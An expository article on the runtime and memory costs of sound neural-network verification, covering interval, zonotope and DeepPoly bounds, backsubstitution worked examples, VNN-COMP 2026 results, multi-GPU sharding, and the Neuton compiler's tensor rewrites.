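# The runtime cost of sound neural-network verification, and how operation rewriting and sparse representations change it

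## What a sound certifier computes

Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this because it runs the network on only a finite sample, and the network may fail on inputs outside that sample. For example, a classifier can give different labels to two images that look the same to a person. Testing every input is also infeasible. An image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images even if each pixel can take only two values, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

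A certifier works with a description of the whole set of permitted inputs instead of checking them one by one. It starts from constraints that all these inputs satisfy, such as a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and works out layer by layer which constraints the neurons must satisfy. The constraints at the output describe a set that contains everything the network can produce from these inputs, and usually some values that it cannot. Computer scientists call such a set an over-approximation, and the general method abstract interpretation. If the set contains no forbidden output, the certifier has proved the property.

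Certifying a network takes far more time and memory than running it. Running it computes one number per neuron, while a certifier may keep, for each neuron, a formula over many others. On larger networks, the analysis can take too long or run out of memory. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, describe a compiler called Neuton that reduces these demands in two ways. It rewrites operations on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) into ones that need less computation, and it stores only the entries of the analysis data that differ from a default value. Both optimisations apply to the bounds that a certifier computes for each neuron.

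### Networks and properties

The networks alternate affine maps with activation functions. An affine map, z = Wx + b, multiplies a vector x by a matrix W and adds a vector b, where W and b hold the learned weights and biases. Convolutional layers, common in image processing, are also affine maps. An activation function acts on each entry of z separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a vector passed between layers is called a neuron.

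A network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs and one output:

- x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

This network is the first part of the example in a 2019 paper by Singh, Gehr and colleagues. Its true output range is [0, 2]. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y is their sum, 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. When neither is positive, y is 0.

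A property is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ is a set of inputs and ψ a set of acceptable outputs. The network f has the property if f(x) lies in ψ for every x in φ. Local robustness is the standard example. In that case, φ contains all the inputs within a small distance of one correctly classified image, and ψ contains the outputs in which the correct class scores highest. For the small network, φ is the square of permitted inputs and ψ is the set of outputs y below 3.5. The network has this property, but whether a certifier can prove it depends on how the certifier describes the neurons.

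### Soundness, completeness and precision

A certifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. The formal condition applies to one operation at a time. Write γ(a) for the set of all values that a description a allows, and T for the rule by which the certifier updates its description when the network applies an operation g. The rule is sound if

g(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T(a)) for every description a.

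A certifier's rule for an operation g is sound if applying g to any value permitted by the old description gives a value permitted by the new one. Applying sound rules in sequence gives a sound analysis of the whole network. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that gives every neuron the range from −∞ to +∞ is sound but proves nothing of interest.

A complete verifier settles every property, either with a proof or with an input that violates it. Certifiers are incomplete because they can only return "unknown" when the enlarged output set reaches outside ψ, even if every real output lies inside it. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word in a narrower sense, in which a kind of description is complete for one operation if it can represent that operation's result exactly. A certifier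 can therefore be exact on every affine map and still fail to settle properties of the network.

Accepting incompleteness makes certification faster. Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that Reluplex, an exact verifier of the time, could need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for a network with 300 neurons. The paper's own certifier, CROWN, computed a guaranteed lower limit on that perturbation for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. This limit may be well below the true minimum, but it is enough for many purposes.

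Precision is how close the computed bounds come to the true range. Experimenters usually measure it as the share of properties that a certifier proves. A more precise sound certifier proves more properties, but it usually takes longer.

### Intervals, zonotopes and polyhedral bounds

The kind of constraint that a certifier keeps for each neuron is its abstract domain. Three domains cover most certifiers in use.

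The interval domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron n, so that l ≤ n ≤ u. To find the lower bound of an affine expression c₀ + Σ cᵢnᵢ, the certifier substitutes the lower bound of nᵢ where the coefficient cᵢ is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses only these rules.

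On the small network, IBP finds that z₁ and z₂ each lie in [−2, 2], that each ReLU lies in [0, 2], and that y lies in [0, 4]. An output of 4 would require z₁ = z₂ = 2, but adding those two equations gives x₁ = 2, which is outside the permitted inputs. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are each as tight as possible, but the bound on y is loose because IBP doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs.

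A zonotope does preserve that dependence. It expresses each neuron as d₀ + Σ dᵢεᵢ, where each noise symbol εᵢ stands for an unknown number in [−1, 1] and may appear in the expressions of several neurons. In the example x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. Nothing has been lost so far, because zonotopes represent affine maps exactly. The loss comes at a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. DeepZ, the zonotope certifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), encloses the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines and uses a fresh noise symbol for the position within the band:

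ReLU(n) becomes ωn + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε_new, with ω = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ω = ½ and μ = 1. The two ReLUs become ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₃ and ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₄. The ε₂ terms cancel in the sum, leaving y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, which has the range [−1, 3]. Intervals give [0, 4], so the upper bound is better but the lower bound is worse. Since both results are sound, a certifier that computes both can keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound, and report [0, 3].

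The polyhedral domain keeps the two numbers l and u and adds two affine expressions over other neurons, L and U, with L ≤ n ≤ U. DeepPoly, the certifier in the 2019 paper by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, and CROWN both use this domain. A general polyhedron can have any number of faces, and tracking them all is infeasible for thousands of neurons, so DeepPoly allows exactly one lower and one upper expression per neuron. Neither this domain nor the zonotope contains the other, but Singh and colleagues judge in their 2025 survey that DeepPoly is often more precise in practice.

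### The ReLU relaxation and backsubstitution

For a neuron that an affine map produces, L and U are both simply the affine expression, with no loss. For r = ReLU(z), where z lies in [l, u], there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and L = U = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and L = U = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the certifier needs a relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the bent graph: U = u(z − l)/(u − l) and L = λz, for some slope λ between 0 and 1.

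The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it stays below the line. The lower line is valid because λz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

Any λ from 0 to 1 is therefore sound, and the choice affects only precision. DeepPoly takes 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, which means 0 when u ≤ −l. CROWN also picks the slopes neuron by neuron. Zhang and colleagues report certified limits up to 26% better than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that had to use the same slope for both lines. In the example the areas tie and DeepPoly takes λ = 0, so r₁ = ReLU(z₁) and r₂ = ReLU(z₂) satisfy

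0 ≤ r₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1 and 0 ≤ r₂ ≤ ½z₂ + 1.

With λ = 0, the lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. A slope of ½ for both neurons would give y ≥ ½z₁ + ½z₂ = x₁ ≥ −1. The zonotope gives the same lower bound because its parallel lines require that slope. A slope of 1 for both neurons would give a lower bound of −2.

Keeping both lower lines, 0 and z, would give even tighter bounds. DeepPoly keeps only one because an expression with p such neurons could otherwise have 2ᵖ different lower bounds after one round of substitution.

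The certifier now has bounds on y in terms of r₁ and r₂, but it needs numbers. It could insert the numerical limits of r₁ and r₂, which would give 4 again. Backsubstitution postpones that step. It replaces each neuron in a bound by that neuron's own affine bound, one layer at a time, until only inputs remain:

1. Start from the definition: y ≤ r₁ + r₂.
2. Replace r₁ and r₂ by their upper lines: y ≤ ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2.
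3. Replace z₁ and z₂ by their definitions: y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2.
4. Insert the largest permitted input, x₁ = 1: y ≤ 3.

The gain comes in the third step, where x₂ cancels. Every coefficient here is positive, so each replacement uses an upper bound. In general the sign decides. In the notation of *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), one step towards a lower bound turns an expression c₀ + Σ cᵢnᵢ into

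c₀ + Σ (cᵢ ≥ 0 ? cᵢLᵢ : cᵢUᵢ),

where the question mark means "if so, the first, otherwise the second". Upper bounds swap L and U. Choosing the wrong one would make the result unsound.

DeepPoly therefore computes the interval [0, 3] for y, which proves that y is below 3.5. IBP computes [0, 4], so it returns "unknown" for the same true statement. Neither method can prove that y is below 2.5, although that is also true.

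Backsubstitution also helps prove robustness, which requires comparing two outputs. The full example in the DeepPoly paper, by Singh and colleagues, adds a neuron v = r₁ − r₂ beside y and then two outputs, o₁ = ReLU(y) + ReLU(v) + 1 and o₂ = ReLU(v). The goal is to prove that o₁ always exceeds o₂. DeepPoly's numerical bounds are [1, 5.5] for o₁ and [0, 2] for o₂, which overlap and so don't prove it. Backsubstituting the difference o₁ − o₂ does, because ReLU(v) cancels and leaves ReLU(y) + 1, which is at least 1.

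Branch and bound adds a search to a certifier. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN split the problem into smaller cases, bound each one, and split again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains α,β-CROWN. Splitting the small network by the signs of z₁ and z₂ gives four cases that need no relaxation. In these cases y equals 2x₁, z₁, z₂ or 0, so the upper bound drops to the true maximum of 2, which also proves that y is below 2.5.

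### From one neuron to a whole layer

The relaxation needs l and u for the input of every ReLU, so a certifier such as DeepPoly runs backsubstitution for the hidden neurons as well as for the output. This makes backsubstitution the most time-consuming part of the analysis. CROWN-IBP reduces the work by bounding the hidden neurons with interval propagation, which is faster, and using linear bounds for the output. On the small network this loses no precision, because intervals already bound z₁ and z₂ as tightly as possible. In deeper networks the intervals widen, which makes the relaxations looser.

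Certifiers carry out these substitutions by storing the coefficients and multiplying matrices, rather than manipulating formulas. In the example, the bound y ≤ r₁ + r₂ is stored as the row (1, 1). To pass back through the ReLUs, the certifier multiplies each entry by the slope of the line bounding its ReLU, which gives (½, ½). To pass back through the affine map, it multiplies that row by the weight matrix, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The result is (1, 0), the coefficients of x₁ and x₂. The certifier accumulates the constant 2 separately. For a layer of m neurons, m such rows form a coefficient matrix, and a single matrix product moves them all back through an affine layer.

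Researchers nevertheless design certifiers one neuron at a time, since that is the natural level for stating a rule and proving it sound. Someone then has to turn the rule into tensor code, which programmers have done by hand for the well-known certifiers, in libraries that each support a fixed set of certifiers. According to the Neuton paper by Singh and colleagues, auto_LiRPA offers IBP, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly; IVAN offers IBP, DeepZ and DeepPoly; and ERAN offers DeepZ and DeepPoly. A researcher with a new domain, or even a variation on an old one, must change the library's internals or start from scratch.

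ConstraintFlow (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) is a small programming language for specifying certifiers. A specification first declares what the certifier records for each neuron, which for DeepPoly is the numbers l and u and the expressions L and U. It then gives one rule for each network operation, written for a representative neuron called `curr` whose inputs are `prev`. Affine expressions over neurons are a built-in type, `PolyExp`, so a user can add or scale them as easily as numbers. The construct `map` applies a function to every pair of neuron and coefficient in such an expression and adds up the results. This lets a user write the sign rule of backsubstitution in one line, `(c >= 0) ? c * n[L] : c * n[U]`, which `traverse` applies repeatedly, moving backwards through the network until a stopping condition chosen by the user is met.

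DeepPoly takes 13 lines in ConstraintFlow, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. The 2024 version is slightly simpler than the original because its ReLU rule always uses the line y = 0 as its lower bound. A tool can also check automatically that the rules in a specification are sound. ConstraintFlow lacked a practical way to run a specification on a real network, because executing the rules neuron by neuron is far too slow.

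Neuton fills the gap by compiling ConstraintFlow specifications into tensor programs. This is hard because a rule for one neuron omits most of the details that tensor code must specify. For example, a rule that multiplies a list of n coefficients by an n × n table could be implemented by matching the coefficients to the table's rows or to its columns. With the list (1, 2) and a 2 × 2 table of ones, matching to rows gives a table with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), while matching to columns gives rows (1, 2) and (1, 2). Both versions run without an error, but only one agrees with the rule. General tensor libraries such as PyTorch choose between them by a fixed convention, which may not match the rule. In a certifier, a mismatch can silently produce unsound bounds.

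Neuton's compiler matches dimensions according to what each one ranges over: the neurons of the current layer, all the neurons that may appear in an expression, or the inputs in a batch. This pass, which Singh and colleagues call shape analysis, inserts every repetition and summation that the rule left implicit. The compiler then applies its rewrite rules and generates Python code that uses Neuton's own sparse tensor format. Neuton runs eight certifiers this way, from specifications of 11 to 67 lines. Four of them are IBP, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP, and no library supports the other four. The generated code does not depend on a particular network, so a user can compile a certifier once and run it on different networks.

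## Why certification runs out of time or memory

Whether a certifier finishes depends on three costs, and an optimisation that lowers one of them may leave the others as they were:

- the arithmetic of one pass, where a pass is one run of the certifier over one set of inputs
- the memory that the pass occupies at its peak
- the number of passes, which is one for a certifier on its own but can run into the millions for a verifier that adds branch and bound

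Verification also involves a trade-off between time and memory. Analysing a thousand input sets together usually takes less time than analysing them one at a time, but needs about a thousand times as much memory for the analysis data.

### The arithmetic of one pass

A network with n inputs and L affine layers of n neurons each, with a ReLU after every layer, has n² weights per layer. Running it once therefore takes L·n² multiplications, which is 1.5 million for L = 6 and n = 500.

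Interval bounds take about the same amount of computation. Each weight multiplies one limit of its input for the lower bound and the other for the upper bound, for a total of 2L·n² multiplications, or 3 million in the example.

Backsubstitution takes far more computation because it carries a coefficient matrix backwards through the network. To bound the neurons of layer k, the certifier starts with that layer's weight matrix, which has one row per neuron, and multiplies it by the weight matrices of layers k − 1, k − 2 and so on down to layer 1. This takes k − 1 products of two n × n matrices, at n³ multiplications each. The ReLU steps between them only rescale entries, at about n² multiplications per step. All the layers together require 0 + 1 + … + (L − 1) = L(L − 1)/2 matrix products. The lower and upper bounds need separate matrices, which doubles the total to L(L − 1)·n³ multiplications,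 or roughly L²·n³.

In the example, this means 30 products of 125 million multiplications each, or 3.75 billion in all, which is 1,250 times as many as for intervals. Doubling the width makes this number eight times as large, and doubling the depth makes it about four times as large. Nearly all the multiplications are used to bound the hidden neurons. If the network ends in ten class scores, bounding those takes only ten rows, which adds 30 million multiplications. Shallower analyses, the subject of a later section, therefore save time mainly on the hidden neurons.

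A zonotope moves forwards through the network, and the amount of computation depends on the number of noise symbols, m. A row of m coefficients represents each neuron, so an affine layer takes n²·m multiplications. m starts at one per input, and each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be either negative or positive, adds one. If no ReLU is unstable, m stays at 500 and the six layers take 0.75 billion multiplications. The total rises to 2.6 billion if every ReLU is unstable, because m then grows to 3,000 by the sixth layer.

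| Domain | Multiplications | With L = 6, n = 500 | Analysis data held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2L·n² | 3 million | up to 6,000 numbers |
| Zonotope | n² times the sum of m over the layers | 0.75 to 2.6 billion | 0.25 to 1.5 million numbers |
| Polyhedral, full backsubstitution | L(L − 1)·n³ | 3.75 billion | about 0.5 million numbers |

The cost of backsubstitution depends only on the shape of the network, while the cost of a zonotope also depends on the size of the input region, because larger regions make more ReLUs unstable. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports timings that fit this. The NNV3 tool uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but add linear constraints on the noise symbols. The paper compares it with MathWorks's implementation of DeepPoly on 25 images and a small residual network. As the permitted change per pixel rose from 1/255 to 8/255, NNV3's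 time rose from 6.1 to 34.9 seconds, while DeepPoly's stayed between 10.3 and 10.4. Both tools proved all 25 images robust at every setting. Some of NNV3's increase probably comes from the optimisation problems it solves for unstable neurons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cost of the noise symbols.

One pass over the network in the example takes 3.75 billion multiplications, which a GPU that performs ten trillion a second would finish in less than a millisecond. Certification becomes slow with wider layers, large batches and repeated passes.

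### What fills the memory

A backsubstitution pass keeps the network's weights and its current coefficient matrices in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, estimate the peak at (d + C)·h² numbers, for d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices held at once. With six layers of 500 neurons and two coefficient matrices, that is 2 million numbers, or 8 MB at four bytes each.

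Because the width is squared, wide layers soon become a problem. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, a hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs has 1.07 billion weights, which take about 4 GB before any analysis begins. When they ran CROWN on a network with this layer and a batch of 2,048 inputs, memory peaked at 26.8 GB. Storing one number per hidden neuron for every input in the batch takes 2 GB, so about ten such arrays would account for the rest.

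A batch is a group of input sets that the program analyses together. Its members share the network's weights, but each has its own bounds and ReLU slopes, and therefore its own coefficient matrices. In the 500-neuron example, two matrices take 2 MB per member, so a batch of 4,096 needs about 8 GB. The amount of arithmetic also grows in proportion to the batch size. A program that translates the certifier's rule literally can need much more memory, because it creates a large intermediate tensor, described in the next section.

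Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect of batch size inside a branch-and-bound search. The network, an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, has only 1.5 MB of weights. Peak memory was 212 MB with 512 subproblems per batch and 1,537 MB with 4,096, or about 0.37 MB per extra subproblem. ReLU slopes took up most of this memory. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the lower slope λ of each unstable ReLU to tighten the bounds. It keeps separate slopes for each subproblem, each output comparison and each layer whose bounds it optimises, so even a small network can fill a GPU's memory.

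A certifier that handles only ordinary matrices needs a lot of memory and computation for convolutional layers, which have many neurons but few weights. Take a layer that maps 16 channels of 32 × 32 values to 16 channels of the same size, using 3 × 3 filters. It has 16,384 output neurons but only 2,304 weights, which it reuses at every position. Flattened into a matrix, the layer has 16,384² entries, or 268 million, and takes more than 1 GB. Each output depends on at most 144 inputs (nine positions in 16 channels), so over 99% of the entries are zero.

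The zeros also slow the computation. Multiplying a full 16,384 × 16,384 coefficient matrix by the flattened layer takes 4.4 trillion multiplications, of which only 39 billion involve a weight that isn't a structural zero. Applying the filters directly avoids the unnecessary multiplications, but the certifier still has to store another 268 million entries for the coefficient matrix unless it uses one of the sparse formats covered later.

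Flattening also affects networks without convolutions. Two-level lattice networks, for example, compute along several separate paths. James Ferlez, who prepared a set of them for the annual verification competition, stacked the paths into fully connected layers because many verifiers accept only that kind of layer. The resulting matrices are mostly zeros, and the largest network has 67 million parameters for just two inputs.

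### The number of passes

Branch and bound repeats the analysis on smaller and smaller subproblems. In the worst case the number of subproblems grows exponentially, and the NP-completeness of verification suggests that no exact method can avoid this. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a verification problem. An exact verifier that always finished in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

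The translation is possible because ReLUs can evaluate logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. One output of the network, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule those out. For an input x in [0, 1], the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere in between. If y₂ is the sum of these expressions, an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

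The exponential cost comes from the number of possible combinations of unstable ReLU states. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is an affine map on that part of the input region, and linear programming can check the property there. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. Thirty unstable ReLUs give about a billion, which would take about 12 days to check at a millisecond each. In this worst case, doubling the speed of each check saves as much time as removing one unstable ReLU, and making it a thousand times as fast saves about as much as removing ten.

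Real searches usually stop far short of the worst case, because a verifier drops a subproblem once the bounds prove the property there. Tighter bounds therefore reduce the number of passes, though each pass may take longer. Faster passes also help, because the verifier can process more subproblems within a fixed time limit.

Even problems built to be hard can be manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 within time limits that averaged 100 seconds per problem. NP-completeness means that no verifier can solve the problem for every network in polynomial time unless P = NP, but it doesn't determine how long a particular network will take.

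### Timeouts, memory failures and unknown answers

A timeout occurs when the program is still running at the end of its time limit. It might have succeeded with a longer limit, faster passes, or tighter bounds that reduce the number of passes. Extra memory helps only if the program can use it to process larger batches.

In a memory failure, the program tries to allocate more memory than is free and crashes, sometimes within seconds, so a longer time limit doesn't help. The remedies are a smaller batch, a more compact representation, code that avoids large intermediate tensors, or more GPUs. A smaller batch is the easiest to try, but it increases the number of rounds, so the run may time out instead.

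A certifier can also finish within its time and memory limits but return "unknown" because its bounds are too loose. More speed or memory does not fix this directly. The certifier needs a more precise analysis or a search, and these are practical only if each pass uses little enough time and memory.

Tumlin and colleagues count timeouts and "unknown" answers separately. They ran an exact and an approximate version of NNV3 on 20 instances of one property of ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 900 seconds. The exact version settled only 11 instances because it timed out on the other nine. The approximate version is less precise but settled more instances, 13, and returned "unknown" on the other seven. It never timed out and took 0.7 seconds on average. On OVAL21, a benchmark of convolutional networks, the approximate version returned "unknown" on 14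 of 30 instances and timed out on six, so a faster implementation would have addressed only a minority of its failures.

### How verifiers performed in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the broadest evidence of what current verifiers can handle. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and the main ("regular") track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 instances. The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Time limits averaged about 140 seconds and ranged from 20 seconds for a set of small text classifiers to 20 minutes for VGGNet16, the largest network.

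Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost: one with a 16 GB GPU, one with a 24 GB GPU, and one with no GPU but 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of ordinary memory. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU. The wide network that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested, at a batch size of 2,048, would not have fit in that GPU's memory.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. It gave one incorrect answer and left 208 instances unsolved. In the previous year it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95.4% (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 regular track added several benchmarks from a separate extended track and a new one that its designer made deliberately hard, so the lower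 share does not mean that the tool became worse.

The results for individual benchmarks are easier to compare, although the exact instances can change between years.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
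| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| CORA | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 |
| Challenging Certified Training | not listed | 360 s | not in the competition | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |

The last five rows account for 190 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve correctly in 2026. All five are image-classification benchmarks.

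Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier solved every VGGNet16 instance but fewer than two-thirds of the vision transformer instances, although the transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters. This is partly because the properties being verified differ. Some VGGNet16 instances allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs unstable. The transformer benchmark allows every pixel to change, and its designers removed the images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. They made a similar selection for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The competition's unsolved shares are therefore measured on problems chosen for their difficulty.

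A larger experiment avoids that selection. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The timeout rate was 1.3% for the two networks he had trained against the largest perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 network, it was 6.6% at normal width and 14.3% when widened. Kaulen had trained all six networks to be easier to verify, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably time out more often.

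SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows roughly how far a verifier gets without branch and bound. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap overstates the value of branch and bound because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but a single round of bounding was clearly not enough on most benchmarks.

The competition results don't show how often verifiers run out of memory, because timeouts, runtime errors and "unknown" answers all score zero and neither year's report counts them separately. The share of instances solved is also accurate only if the reported proofs are correct. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, in under two seconds each, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples, and its designers warn that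 it may not expose unsound answers.

### Splitting the work over several GPUs

A network that is too large for one GPU may fit on several. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models and tested both on two GPUs. They rejected a third technique, which gives each GPU its own group of layers, because backsubstitution passes through every layer and the GPUs would have to keep sending each other whole weight matrices.

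Tensor parallelism splits the computation inside each layer. With two GPUs and a pair of consecutive layers, each GPU stores half of the first layer's neurons and the second-layer weights that apply to their outputs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs then add these together. Splitting both the weights and the coefficient matrices across P GPUs reduces the estimated peak memory from (d + C)·h² to (d + C)·h²/P. On the network with 262,144 hidden neurons, memory per GPU fell by about half, from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

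The saving makes the bounds less precise. The certifier needs numerical bounds for the ReLUs inside each split pair, and computing them by backsubstitution would require communication at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead. With one split pair, the final bounds matched those from a single GPU to within 10⁻⁷. With two pairs they were off by 2.5 to 5.6, and with three pairs by up to 792. All the bounds remained sound, but a certifier is unlikely to prove anything useful about a classifier when its bounds on the scores are hundreds of units too loose.

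Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage. Each GPU keeps a fraction of every weight matrix. Just before a layer's turn, the GPUs assemble the full matrix, and they delete it again once they have used it. The arithmetic does not change, and in all eight tests the bounds were identical to the single-GPU bounds down to the last bit. The estimate of peak memory is

h²·(d/P + 1 + C),

where the 1 stands for the matrix currently in use. The coefficient matrices stay whole, which limits the benefit. With four layers and two coefficient matrices, the estimate is 6h² on one GPU and 5h² on two, and it never falls below 3h² however many GPUs there are.

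| Network | Peak memory on one GPU | Peak memory per GPU with full sharding on two | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

These savings are larger than the 12% to 21% that the formula predicts for four layers. Memory use had already fallen by 82% to 90% before the analysis started, although dividing the weights between two GPUs can at most halve the weights each one holds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the excess to extra buffers in the single-GPU version. If they are right, a single-GPU program without those buffers might achieve part of the same saving. Full sharding saved almost nothing for widths of 1,024 or less. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not report running times, so the delay from assembling every matrix is unknown.

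Full sharding also made little difference in branch and bound. An early comparison had suggested a 27-fold advantage, but the single-GPU version was automatically enlarging its batches, so the two versions were not doing the same work. Once both processed the same subproblems, peak memory for the small MNIST network was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. For a large CIFAR-100 network it was 4.6 GB either way, because the weights took up only 95 MB while the adjustable ReLU slopes took up more than 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among the GPUs.

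## Rewriting tensor operations without changing the result

Splitting an analysis over several GPUs doesn't reduce the total computation, but a compiler can reduce it by replacing a sequence of tensor operations with one that produces the same numbers using less of it. Neuton does this with a small set of rewrite rules.

### What a rewrite rule is

A rewrite rule consists of a pattern, a condition and a replacement. When the compiler finds the pattern in a program and can prove that the condition holds, it substitutes the replacement. The rule is correct if the pattern and the replacement evaluate to the same tensor for every input that meets the condition. For example, replacing x/x with 1 is correct under the condition that x is not zero. This definition assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, so the two results can differ in the last digits, which a later section covers.

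A correct rewrite does not change any bound, so the certifier proves the same properties as before and the existing soundness proof still applies.

Changing the algorithm changes the bounds. CROWN-IBP is sound and faster than DeepPoly, but it needs its own soundness proof and proves fewer properties on some networks. Other algorithm changes save time and also tighten the bounds. An experiment that compares the running times of different algorithms should therefore also report their precision, whereas a test of a correct rewrite needs to report only running times because the bounds stay the same.

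### One backsubstitution step, translated literally

To follow one step of backsubstitution, it is easiest to leave out the sign rule at first and always use the lower bound, as Singh and colleagues do in their running example. Let C be the coefficient matrix, with m rows for the neurons that the certifier is bounding and n columns for the neurons in their expressions. Let L be the n × n table whose row k holds the coefficients of neuron k's lower bound. The new coefficients are

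D[i, j] = Σₖ C[i, k] · L[k, j].

A literal translation into tensor operations has four steps:

1. Repeat C n times along a new last axis, so that each coefficient lines up with a whole row of L.
2. Repeat L m times along a new first axis, with one copy for each row of C.
3. Multiply the two m × n × n tensors entry by entry.
4. Add up the products along the middle axis, k, which leaves an m × n matrix.

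The small network from the first section shows the steps at work. Besides y = r₁ + r₂, take the neuron v = r₁ − r₂ from the fuller DeepPoly example. After the step through the ReLUs, the upper bounds are y ≤ ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2 and v ≤ ½z₁ + 1, so C has the rows (½, ½) and (½, 0). The next table describes the affine map and has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Step 3 produces one 2 × 2 slice for each bound:

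- for y, the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), whose columns add up to (1, 0)
- for v, the rows (½, ½) and (0, 0), whose columns add up to (½, ½)

Hence y ≤ x₁ + 2 and v ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1. The program created eight products to obtain four coefficients.

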